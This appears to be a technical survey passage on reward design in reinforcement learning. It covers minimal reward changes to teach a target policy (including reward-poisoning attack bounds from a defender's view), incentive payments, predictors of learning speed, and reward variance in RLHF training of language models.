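Write R for the original reward, R′ for the new one, π† for the target policy and ε for the margin by which it has to win. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, minimize the distance between R′ and R subject to two sets of constraints:

- Q(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)) for every state and action
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than the target action

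P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The first set defines the long-run values. The second requires the *action gap*, the difference in long-run value between the best and second-best actions in a state, to be at least ε in every state.

The usual equation for optimal values contains a maximum over actions, which would make the problem nonlinear. The second set of constraints guarantees that the target action is best, so its value can replace the maximum. If P is known, the constraints are then linear in the unknowns R′ and Q, and the problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. If the designer can also change the transition probabilities, some constraints multiply one unknown by another, and the problem is no longer convex in general, as Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) explain in *Policy Teaching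 in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*.

Comparing the target with every other policy would need too many constraints. The corridor, with 59 two-way decisions, has 2⁵⁹ − 1 alternatives. In an earlier paper, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the target with policies that differ from it in a single state, which leaves 59 comparisons in the corridor. Their solver took less than a second on a problem with 100 states.

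A solution always exists if the designer can change the reward for every state and action. Ma, Sun and colleagues prove this with a reward unrelated to the original task. The reward is (1 − γ)ε for the target action and −γε for any other, which gives an action gap of exactly ε in every state.

### Where the change falls

Suppose there is only one state, the first action earns 1, the second earns 0, and the designer wants the agent to choose the second by a margin of 0.1. The difference between the two rewards has to change by 1.1. If the designer measures distance as the square root of the summed squared changes, the smallest change lowers the first reward and raises the second by equal amounts, giving rewards of 0.45 and 0.55 at a distance of about 0.78. If the designer adds up absolute changes instead, the distance is 1.1 however the change is split between lowering the first reward and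 raising the second, including when only the first is lowered, to −0.1, or only the second is raised, to 1.1.

The choice of measure matters more when there are several competing actions. The table shows the smallest reward changes that make the third of three actions optimal when the actions originally earn 1, 1 and 0.

| Measure of distance | New rewards | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 1, 1, 1.1 | 1.1 |
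| Least squares | 0.63, 0.63, 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Largest single change | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.55 |

Minimizing the first measure puts the whole change on the target action, because lowering the rewards of both rival actions would double the total change. Ma, Sun and colleagues likewise found that minimizing the sum of absolute changes altered only a small fraction of the rewards in their data. Such a change is sparse, which is different from making the reward itself sparse, the aim of Devidze's method ExpRD. Minimizing the last measure spreads the change as widely as possible.

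*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple rule for least squares when actions don't affect which state comes next. In each state, the rule lowers any other action's reward that is above a threshold to that threshold, leaves lower rewards unchanged, and sets the target action's reward just above the threshold. In the two-action example, the threshold is 0.45, so a third action worth 0.4 would keep its reward.

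The size of a reward change can also be measured by adding up the alterations an agent receives over time. By this measure, raising the reward for the target action adds to the total every time the agent takes that action. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore also study a version that only lowers the rewards of other actions, so the alteration per step shrinks as the agent stops taking them.

### Paying an agent with unknown preferences

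A designer who wants to influence people can usually add to their rewards but not lower them. In *policy teaching*, an interested party pays an agent to follow a certain policy. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, add a payment Δ(s) ≥ 0 to the agent's own reward in each state, and the agent plans with the sum. The expected discounted total of the payments under the target policy must stay within a budget. This total and the constraints that make the target policy optimal are both linear, so a linear program can find the cheapest payments.

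Rewarding states instead of actions makes it impossible to make some policies strictly optimal. For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. No state rewards can make it strictly prefer staying in both cases, because preferring to stay in A requires A to have a higher value than B, and preferring to stay in B requires the opposite.

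The harder problem is that the party may not know what the agent wants. Inferring a reward from observed behaviour isn't enough, because many rewards explain the same behaviour and the payment has to be the right size. Zhang and Parkes note that five dollars off won't sell a car to someone who needed a much larger discount. Their method works by trial and error:

1. Find all the rewards that would explain the agent's behaviour so far.
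2. Guess one of them, and compute payments that would induce the target policy if the guess were right.
3. Offer the payments and watch what the agent does.
4. If it does something else, rule out every reward that is inconsistent with this response, and guess again.

The margin guarantees that this process ends. Since the payments were meant to work with some slack, a failure rules out the guess and a small box of rewards around it, and only finitely many such boxes fit into the space of possible rewards. A larger margin makes the boxes larger, so the process needs fewer guesses in the worst case. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) later gave conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, and extended the method to target policies that specify only part of the agent's behaviour.

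Often the interested party has no particular policy in mind and wants the best behaviour it can induce within a budget of added reward. Zhang and Parkes (2008) show in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They prove this by turning the knapsack problem into a policy teaching problem. The agent decides whether to carry each of a series of items and dislikes their weight, while the party values the items and must compensate the agent with added reward, up to the budget. Finding the best set of items for the agent to carry is then the knapsack problem.

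They tested their method on a simulated child who likes to stop at the park on the way home from school and whose parents can offer limited rewards for coming home. With the best way of choosing guesses, the method took fewer than 7 rounds on average at every problem size, up to 16 states. Computing the payments took about 20 seconds with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes with 20 states, so the method was limited to small problems.

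Both 2008 papers assume that the agent plans perfectly and doesn't hold out for larger incentives. A learning agent might respond slowly to an incentive, and the party offering it could mistake slow learning for a different preference.

### How large does the change have to be?

Ma, Sun and colleagues, as well as Rakhsha and colleagues, study the same mathematics as a security problem, in which an attacker changes an agent's rewards to make it learn a policy the attacker chose. A reward designer can also use their bounds to estimate how much the rewards must change to make a target policy optimal, before solving the optimization problem.

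Let D be the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, measured in the original long-run values, plus the margin ε. Ma and colleagues prove that the smallest possible value of the largest single change lies between

½(1 − γ)D and ½(1 + γ)D.

The upper bound comes from raising the value of every target action by D/2 and lowering the value of every other action by D/2. In every state, the target action's value then exceeds that of any other action by at least ε. Converting these values back into rewards changes each reward by at most D/2 for the action itself plus γD/2 for the states that follow.

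With a discount factor of 0.9, the bounds are 0.05D and 0.95D, a wide range. The size of the reward change depends on how much value the agent gives up, and it can give up little even when its behaviour changes a lot. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent originally walked to a nearby exit worth 1, and the target policy led to a more distant exit worth 2. The least-squares change had a size of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards.

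The version by Rakhsha and colleagues uses the average reward per step. For each state and alternative action, they take the gain in average reward from switching to that action in that state alone, add the margin, and divide by the share of time the agent would then spend in the state. Because of this division, rarely visited states need larger reward changes. If two policies are equally good, the margin is 0.1, and the agent spends 1% of its time in the state where they differ, the rewards there have to differ by 10. A margin in average reward is therefore not interchangeable with a margin in long-run action values.

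For a defender, the lower bounds are the useful ones. If no reward can change by more than 0.05D in the example above, a tamperer can't make the whole target policy optimal by the desired margin, though the agent's behaviour may still change in some states. This protection weakens as the agent becomes more far-sighted, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the limit falls to 0.005D. The lower bound for average reward also shrinks when different actions lead to very different next states, and it is zero in a deterministic task like the corridor. Limits on tampering are therefore not enough. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic took another approach in a 2021 paper on defences, designing agents that are robust to altered rewards.

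### Ruling out actions instead of choosing a policy

A designer may know only what the agent must not do, such as walk along the edge of a cliff. Banihashem and colleagues call the forbidden actions *inadmissible*. They look for a reward under which every policy within ε of optimal avoids these actions in the states it visits. Among such rewards, they minimize

distance from the original reward − λ × performance on the original reward,

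where λ sets how much the designer values performance.

The designer can efficiently compute the reward for any single target policy, but now has to choose the target as well. The number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even if performance doesn't count (λ = 0). It is also NP-hard to guarantee an answer within a factor of nearly √(|S||A|) of the smallest change, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, that factor would be about 20. The problem is hard because actions affect later states. If they didn't, the designer could pick the best admissible action in each state and apply the threshold rule.

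For the general case they propose a local search:

1. Start with the admissible policy that does best on the original reward, and compute the cost of making it optimal.
2. Go through the states it visits, starting with those where its action gives up the most value.
3. In each one, forbid the current action as well, find the best remaining policy, and compute its cost.
4. Switch to the new policy if it improves the objective, and start again from step 2. Stop when no state offers an improvement.

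The table compares this search with two simpler choices of target in three small grid worlds, with λ = 1. Lower scores are better.

| Environment | Best admissible policy | Policy with the smallest worst-case loss of value in any state it visits | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Actions that could be hacked | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

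The search can't do worse than the first column, because it starts there. In the second environment, where the agent has to avoid a goal worth 50, the designer gives up a goal worth 10. The search steers the agent to a goal worth 5 instead, because this takes a smaller change to the rewards. In the cliff environment, the policy in the middle column never reaches the goal and steps back and forth between the start and the cell below it. These experiments used a perfect planner as the agent, so they provide no evidence about learning speed.

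### One incentive for many agents

The methods so far design a reward for one agent in one situation. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, consider a leader who sets one incentive for many followers. Each follower has a *context*, such as its own preferences or the weather, which the leader doesn't control. The leader chooses the parameters x to minimize the average loss

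F(x) = 𝔼[f(x, π*(x, ξ), ξ)],

where ξ is the context and π*(x, ξ) is the follower's best response to the incentive in that context.

A shared incentive can require much larger total bonuses than individual ones. Suppose half the agents prefer the first of two actions by 1 and the other half prefer it by only 0.2. A bonus of 0.3 for the second action makes the agents with the weaker preference switch by a margin of 0.1, and the average bonus received is 0.15 per agent. Getting everyone to switch by at least that margin takes a bonus of 1.1, which every agent then receives. The average rises by 0.95, or 1.90 for each additional agent who switches, although each of them needs only 1.1.

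Thoma and colleagues follow the gradient of F and, like Yang and colleagues, give each follower an entropy bonus so that this gradient exists. Their contribution is to estimate the gradient from samples of the followers' behaviour, so the leader doesn't need to know how they learn. Sampling adds noise, so the method needs on the order of 1/δ⁴ outer steps to bring the length of the gradient below δ, compared with 1/δ² for methods that compute the gradient exactly. Halving δ therefore multiplies the number of steps by 16 instead of 4. Like the other gradient methods, this one may not find the best possible result, whereas the linear program for a single known agent finds the smallest possible payments.

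### Why the smallest change can be slow to learn from

If the original reward doesn't already favor the target policy by the margin ε, the minimal change makes the smallest action gap exactly ε, since any further change would add to the distance from the original reward. A designer who chooses a tiny margin to keep the change small therefore gets a reward that barely separates the right action from the wrong one.

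The one-state example shows how bad this trade can be. Suppose each reward the agent receives has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the number of times the agent has to try each action before the true gap is as large as two standard errors of the estimated difference.

| Margin | New rewards | Least-squares distance | Tries per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4995 and 0.5005 | 0.708 | 8,000,000 |
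| 0.1 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.778 | 800 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1.414 | 8 |

Raising the margin from 0.001 to 0.1 requires a 10% larger reward change and reduces the number of tries by a factor of 10,000. For agents that learn as they act, Rakhsha and colleagues give a related upper bound on the expected number of off-target actions, which is proportional to 1/ε if the agent's other properties stay the same. Because this is an upper bound, a particular agent may take fewer off-target actions than it suggests, even with a small margin.

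In the corridor, the original reward already makes the target policy optimal, with a smallest action gap of about 0.0026. If the designer requires a margin of 0.002, the smallest change is therefore zero, and the agent still takes an average of 3,540 steps to reach its first success.

A larger margin doesn't guarantee fast learning either. One way to get a margin of 0.1 in the corridor is to raise the reward at the goal from 1 to 40, but the agent still receives nothing until it gets there, so the first success takes as long as before. Another is to keep the goal reward at 1 and penalize each step left just enough to widen the gap to 0.1, which takes a penalty of about 0.097 in the first cell and 0.0025 in the last. Q-learning then needs to try going left only once in each cell and, apart from its random exploratory moves, reaches the goal within 176 steps.

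The penalties also change the reward less, by a total of about 4 compared with 39, so small changes and fast learning don't always conflict. But neither the distance nor the margin depends on how soon the agent learns which action is better. For a designer who wants fast learning, it makes more sense to keep the constraints and replace the distance with a measure of how quickly the agent learns from a reward.

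## Can one tell how fast a reward will teach without training an agent?

Replacing the distance with a measure of learning speed helps only if the measure takes little compute. If a formula can predict learning speed from the reward, the rules of the environment and the target policy, the designer can maximize the predicted speed subject to the constraints that keep the target policy optimal. This is an ordinary optimization problem that doesn't require training an agent, but the quality of its solution depends on how accurate the formula's predictions are.

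### The ideal reward and its catch

A three-cell corridor illustrates what the formula should detect. The agent earns a reward of 1 for stepping right from the last cell, which ends the episode, and 0 for any other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible returns from the three cells are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The table uses these returns as potentials, with a potential of 0 after the exit.

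| Cell | Shaped reward for a step right | Shaped reward for a step left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

Looking one step ahead is enough here, as in the longer corridor. This holds in any task when the potentials are the optimal values, because the shaped reward then equals Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the amount by which action a falls short of the best action.

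The catch is still that the designer needs the solution first. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, call this circular.

A designer with only a rough idea of the values can still help. Suppose the designer undervalues the middle cell at 0.7. Stepping right from the first cell now earns −0.18 and stepping left earns −0.081, so an agent that looks one step ahead wrongly goes left. But the next step right earns 0.2, so an agent that looks two steps ahead goes right. The designer's error doesn't change the optimal policy, but it increases the lookahead needed to find it.

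### Subjective discount and action gap

Sowerby and colleagues measure lookahead with the *subjective discount*, the smallest discount factor γ̃ such that the target policy is optimal at every discount from γ̃ up to the environment's own γ. The agent still learns with γ, and the designer uses γ̃ only to judge the reward. BARFI's penalty on the discount factor applies a similar idea during training. In the three-cell corridor, the subjective discount is 0 for the ideal reward and about 0.31 for the reward with the undervalued cell.

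With the sparse reward, going right is optimal at every discount above zero, so under this definition alone the sparse reward would score almost as well as the ideal one. Sowerby and colleagues therefore also require an action gap of at least 0.01.

The action gap alone doesn't predict how fast an agent will learn either. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, so it leaves all the gaps unchanged. In the middle cell, going right beats going left by 0.171 under both the sparse reward and the ideal one. Their gaps differ only when the agent discounts more heavily. At a discount of 0, the sparse reward has no gap in the first two cells, while the ideal reward still has gaps of 0.081 and 0.171. The relevant measure is therefore the gap that remains for a short-sighted agent.

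Sowerby and colleagues compute such rewards with a linear program. For a chosen γ̃, it finds the rewards R and the margin δ that

- maximize δ,
- subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ for every state s and every non-target action a, once with discount γ and once with γ̃,
- and to −1 ≤ R ≤ 1.

The solver can treat Q as linear in R because the designer calculates beforehand how much the agent will encounter each rewarded feature, such as "at the goal", under the target policy. The constraints resemble those for the smallest reward change, but here the solver maximizes the margin and has no original reward to stay close to. Without the limits on R, it could increase the margin indefinitely by scaling up all the rewards.

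### How well the measures predicted speed

In a first test, Sowerby and colleagues ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of the 5,000 correct rewards from the random search in the small grid world, averaging over 1,000 runs. The correlation between subjective discount and learning speed was imperfect, but rewards with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning.

The lowest subjective discount in the random search was about 0.55, while the linear program reduced it to almost zero. The reward it found was −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 at the goal and −1 in the lava, compared with −0.04, 1 and −1 for the textbook reward. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's top-rated action matched the target policy 88,364 times with the optimized reward and 83,666 times with the textbook one. That is 6% more correct choices, or 29% fewer wrong ones.

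The corridor of 60 cells allowed a comparison of different kinds of reward.

| Training reward | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | None, because the gap is too small |
| −1 per step | 0.9249 |
| −1 per step, 1 at the goal | 0.9238 |
| The same, with −0.7 at every third cell | 0.9510 |
| The same, with optimized rewards at every third cell | 0.8232 |
| Optimized reward for every cell | 0.2128 |

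The measure matches the learning speeds described earlier, including the slower learning with constant subgoal rewards and the faster learning with rising ones. With constant rewards, the smallest gap is only about 0.0099, because an agent that steps back from a subgoal can soon return and collect the subgoal's milder penalty again. In the last row, the rewards follow a jagged upward path and stay negative until the goal.

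However, learning in the grid world was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, so a designer who simply minimizes the discount will set it too low. Sowerby and colleagues suspect that a kind of regularization is the cause. Requiring good decisions from a very short-sighted agent may also limit how large the solver can make the gaps.

### What the measures leave out

The success with step penalties is also less impressive than it looks. The step penalty's smallest action gap is 0.0485, 20 times the goal reward's 0.0024. But the step penalty is the goal reward with a constant potential of 1 added and the result multiplied by 20. The potential doesn't change the gaps, so the whole difference comes from the multiplication. If the table starts at zero, multiplying every reward by 20 multiplies every entry by 20 and changes none of the agent's choices, so the larger gap can't be why the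 agent learns faster. It learns faster because, as Koenig and Simmons explained, penalties make untried actions look better than tried ones.

Zhou and colleagues came across the same effect through a different approach. They regard the linear program as impractical because it needs detailed knowledge of the environment, so they replace it with a simple rule. The designer sorts the states into tiers from worst to best and gives each tier a penalty more than 1/(1 − γ) times that of the tier above. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the rewards could be 0 at the goal, then −0.1, −1.1, −11.1 and so on for lower tiers. In one test, an agent had to collect four flags in order before going to a goal, and each flag moved it up a tier. Q-learning was faster with the tiered reward than with a plain step penalty.

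Learning was orders of magnitude slower with the tier rewards added to the step penalty as potentials than with the penalty alone, although shaping leaves the action gaps unchanged. If a tier has a potential of −100, for example, every step that stays inside it earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10. This outweighs the penalty of 1, so actions the agent has tried look better than untried ones and it stops exploring. When Zhou and colleagues started the agent's value table at 100,000 instead of zero, the agent explored under all three rewards, and the tiered reward was still the fastest. Such differences depend on the agent's starting values, so a formula that takes only the reward and the environment as inputs can't predict them.

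Neural networks add another complication. More tiers led to faster learning in most of the tests, but in a four-room maze that the agent saw as images, learning was fastest with five tiers and slowed with more. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to rescaling all rewards to between −1 and 0, which squeezed the better tiers to within about a millionth of zero, so the agent could hardly tell them apart.

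Another approach starts from a proven upper bound on an algorithm's losses. The learning algorithm *UCRL2* has such a bound, originally based on how long it takes to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this travel time is the same for every reward, and replaces it with the *maximum expected hitting cost*, which also counts the reward the agent misses on the way. Potential-based shaping can change this cost, and therefore the bound. But it is only an upper bound, and only for UCRL2 and similar algorithms, so a lower cost doesn't prove that a Q-learning agent will learn faster. Devidze's informativeness score instead checks action gaps over several planning horizons.

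### Reward variance in language models

None of these measures suits a language model, because nobody can list its states or write down its target policy. For *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward model's scores, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a measure in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that needs only sampled responses and their scores. This measure, the *reward variance*, is how much rewards vary across the responses the model currently writes to a prompt, calculated as the average squared difference from their mean.

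The link to speed comes from the policy gradient. Each response changes the policy in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average, so if the likely responses get nearly the same reward, the policy barely changes. In the two-action task used earlier for LIRPG, the average update is p(1 − p)D and the reward variance is p(1 − p)D², where D is the difference in reward between the actions. Both shrink if D is small or if the agent almost never tries one of the actions.

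Razin and colleagues prove that the time a model needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The gradient can't start small and then quickly grow, because its rate of change is small too. The theorem covers improvement on any reward, including the true reward that the reward model approximates.

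This bound shows that low variance makes learning slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for the basic policy gradient method, a guaranteed minimum improvement that grows in proportion to a prompt's reward variance. The paper uses this result to choose training prompts, not rewards.

### Why a more accurate reward can be slower

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while variance depends on how far apart they are, so a reward can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a model writes responses A, B and C about a third of the time each, and almost never writes the best response, D.

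| Response, best first | Probability | Accurate reward | Inaccurate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | almost 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1/3 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The accurate reward ranks all six pairs correctly, and the inaccurate one only two. But the inaccurate reward has a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.00007 for the accurate one, and initially raises the logit of A 57 times as fast. For a designer with a small training budget, the inaccurate reward is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, in extreme cases, training with a perfectly accurate reward can take arbitrarily long, while a reward that ranks nearly every pair wrong works quickly.

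They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five more reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses from elsewhere, and put all the rewards on the same scale. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but compressed the differences between scores.

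| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. The advantage doesn't last, because gains from an imperfect reward level off sooner and can reverse. The optimal reward problem has the same pattern, and here the agent's limitation is a short training budget.

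After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation with the gain in true reward to 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, though the researchers note that it doesn't always. These figures come from only six rewards, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow.

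Variance also depends on the language model being trained. If one model sometimes writes a certain good response and another almost never does, a reward that singles out that response works for the first model but not the second. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the language model. The reward model with the highest variance raised the training reward most for every language model, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise accordingly. A developer therefore can't tell from a public ranking which reward model will work best for a particular language model.

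### Can a designer just raise the variance?

Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, but it amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate as much as the signal. Rescaling didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues.

A popular training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), already rescales. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Researchers disagree about whether the division helps:

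- *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the gradient's error that grows as the variance shrinks, so a prompt with a hundredth of the variance has a hundred times the minimum squared error.
- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing does harm when rewards are noisy and close together. With a learned reward model, leaving the division out improved both the quality and the variety of responses.
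- *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it on the grounds that the variance indicates how sharply the gradient changes, and so how large a step is safe. On two sets of mathematics problems, it helped most in the middle of training.

These findings are compatible if the division helps with reliable rewards, such as checked answers to mathematics problems, and hurts with noisy ones.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, change the spacing of the rewards instead of their scale. For each group of responses, their method, GRPOVI, raises the variance of the rewards as far as possible while keeping the same average, staying within the allowed range and never reversing a ranking. The new rewards take at most three values: the maximum for the best responses, the minimum for the worst and one value in between. If four equally likely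 responses have rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the variance rises from 0.0125 to 0.2075.

They fine-tuned a Pythia model with two reward models, using groups of eight responses and four runs per method. After the same number of steps, GRPOVI reached a clearly higher true reward than GRPO, again with ArmoRM as the judge. The theorem about variance doesn't explain this well, because GRPO afterwards divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the increase in variance. In the example, the four responses end up with weights of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 under GRPO and 1.21, 0.77, −0.99 and −0.99 under GRPOVI, which have the same spread but a different shape. The gain may come from treating responses more like passes and fails, which would also make training less sensitive to small errors in the reward model.

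### When high variance misleads

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a case in which the reward with the higher variance teaches more slowly. It considers a model that often writes a mediocre response and rarely the best one. For example, the model might write the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 92% and a bad one 7%, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. Each response's logit grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. The mediocre response is slightly above average and very common, so its logit at first grows 35 times as fast as the best response's, and the best response becomes even rarer. Once the model writes almost only the mediocre response, the reward variance collapses and learning stalls.

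If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, only the best response has an above-average reward, and its probability rises from the start. Yet the initial variance is 0.04 with this reward and 0.21 with the true one. Measuring variance at the start of training would therefore favor the true reward, even though it teaches more slowly.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. But their bounds on the two training times grow at only slightly different rates. Leaving out constants, the ratio is about 3 when the best response has a probability of one in a million. The proof also treats responses as unrelated. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it can help with learning the best one, and rewarding it may even be necessary.

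The same effect can make partial credit backfire. Shang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, giving it either half a point for each instruction it followed or one point only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while with the all-or-nothing reward it learned both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. But for some pairs of unequal difficulty, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting probabilities don't determine which reward to use.

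Shang and colleagues also used their theory to make accuracy a better predictor of how much training will raise the true reward. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse responses score below the language model's current average, since training won't make such responses more common. They compared it with ordinary accuracy on four language models, each trained with 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is too weak a predictor to replace a trial run.

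## Can a reward be sparse and readable and still speed up learning?

The ideal potential-based reward speeds up learning, but it is hard for a person to interpret. In a grid world with 49 cells and four actions, it is a table of 196 numbers. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise called ExpRD, which gives rewards in only a few states and chooses both the states and the rewards to speed up learning.

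They also describe two uses for readable rewards that don't involve human learners. In robotics, engineers often specify complex tasks through subgoals or logical rules, which give the reward a simple structure. And if someone suspects that an attacker has altered a reward, a short list of numbers is easier to check than a full table. Devidze adds that an instructor can use a readable reward to see where a student is struggling.

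ExpRD measures readability by counting the states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. This count is easy to compute but is only a rough proxy for readability. A penalty of 1 for every step is easy to understand, but it scores worst because it is non-zero in every state. A reward that is non-zero in only six states scores better, but with four actions per state it can contain 24 unrelated numbers, and the reader has to work out how they interact. The most readable reward by this measure is zero everywhere, which is useless for learning.

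### How ExpRD scores a reward

ExpRD is teacher-driven. It takes as inputs the rules of the environment, a task reward that is non-zero only in goal states, and an optimal policy with its long-run values. The new reward has to satisfy constraints much like those for the smallest reward change:

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + gap(s)

for every state s and every action a that is not optimal for the task. Here π† is the target policy, Q is its long-run value under the new reward, and gap(s) is the action gap under the task reward. The margin therefore differs from state to state, instead of being a single number that the designer picks.

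Among the rewards that meet these constraints, ExpRD looks for the most informative one. Write Q_h(s, a) for the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the target policy for h more steps. The optimality gap at horizon h is

δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π†(s)) − Q_h(s, a),

the amount by which the target action looks better to someone who adds up rewards only that far ahead. The informativeness score compares it with δ\*(s, a), the full long-run gap under the task reward:

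I(R) = −Σ max(0, δ\*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a)).

The sum runs over a chosen set of horizons, all states and all non-optimal actions. It is a *hinge loss*, which counts shortfalls but gives no credit for a gap larger than the original. The best possible score is 0, which the ideal potential-based reward achieves because its gaps are the same at every horizon.

The three-cell corridor from the previous section illustrates the score. Its discount factor is 0.9, and here no reward may exceed 1 in absolute value. The long-run gaps are 0.081, 0.171 and 0.19. The table gives the total shortfall at horizons 0, 1 and 2 for the best reward that uses only certain cells.

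| Cells with rewards | Horizon 0 | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.252 | 0.081 | 0 | −0.333 |
| First and last | 0.171 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Middle and last | 0.081 | 0 | 0 | −0.081 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who can add rewards in only one more cell should choose the middle one. One reward function that reaches the score of −0.081 gives 0.09 for stepping right from the middle cell and −0.081 for stepping left from the middle or last cell.

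The penalty in the last cell comes from the constraints and shows how they repair a typical hand-made reward. Suppose a designer adds only a bonus of 0.3 for stepping right from the middle cell. An agent in the last cell can then repeatedly step back and collect the bonus, which is worth 1.42, while leaving is worth 1. The constraints prevent this by requiring a penalty of at least 0.27 for stepping back, which cancels the discounted value of the next bonus.

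Devidze and colleagues state that, under the constraints, every policy that is optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the task. With a single target policy, this can fail if the task has equally good actions. Suppose two actions lead equally well from state A to state B, and the target policy uses the first. Apart from the overall cap, the constraints don't limit the reward for the second action, so a large reward there could make it worthwhile to keep going back to A. Using every optimal policy as a target prevents this, but there can be a huge number of them, and the experiments used only one.

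### Choosing the states

The designer sets a budget of B rewarded states in addition to the goal states. ExpRD fills the budget greedily:

1. Start with rewards in the goal states only.
2. For each remaining state, find the highest-scoring reward that uses the states chosen so far and this one.
3. Keep the state that raises the score most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Step 2 is a concave maximization with linear constraints, so a standard solver finds the best answer. With 48 candidate states and a budget of five, the greedy search solves 230 such problems, while trying every combination would mean solving about 1.7 million. A designer who thinks certain states make good subgoals can add a bonus for choosing them. If the weight on this bonus is very large, the bonus determines which states are chosen and ExpRD only sets the rewards.

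A greedy search can miss the best combination. Devidze and colleagues prove that, for a version of the score with a penalty on large rewards, it achieves at least a share 1 − e^(−c) of the best possible improvement over rewarding only the goal states, where

c = κ × (m/M) × d²/(D² + d²).

The numbers m and M are lower and upper limits on the score's curvature. The score's slope is at least d with respect to the rewards of any state left out, and at most D with respect to the rewards of the states already chosen. The last factor, κ, is at most 1 and depends on how much room the constraints leave for changing the reward.

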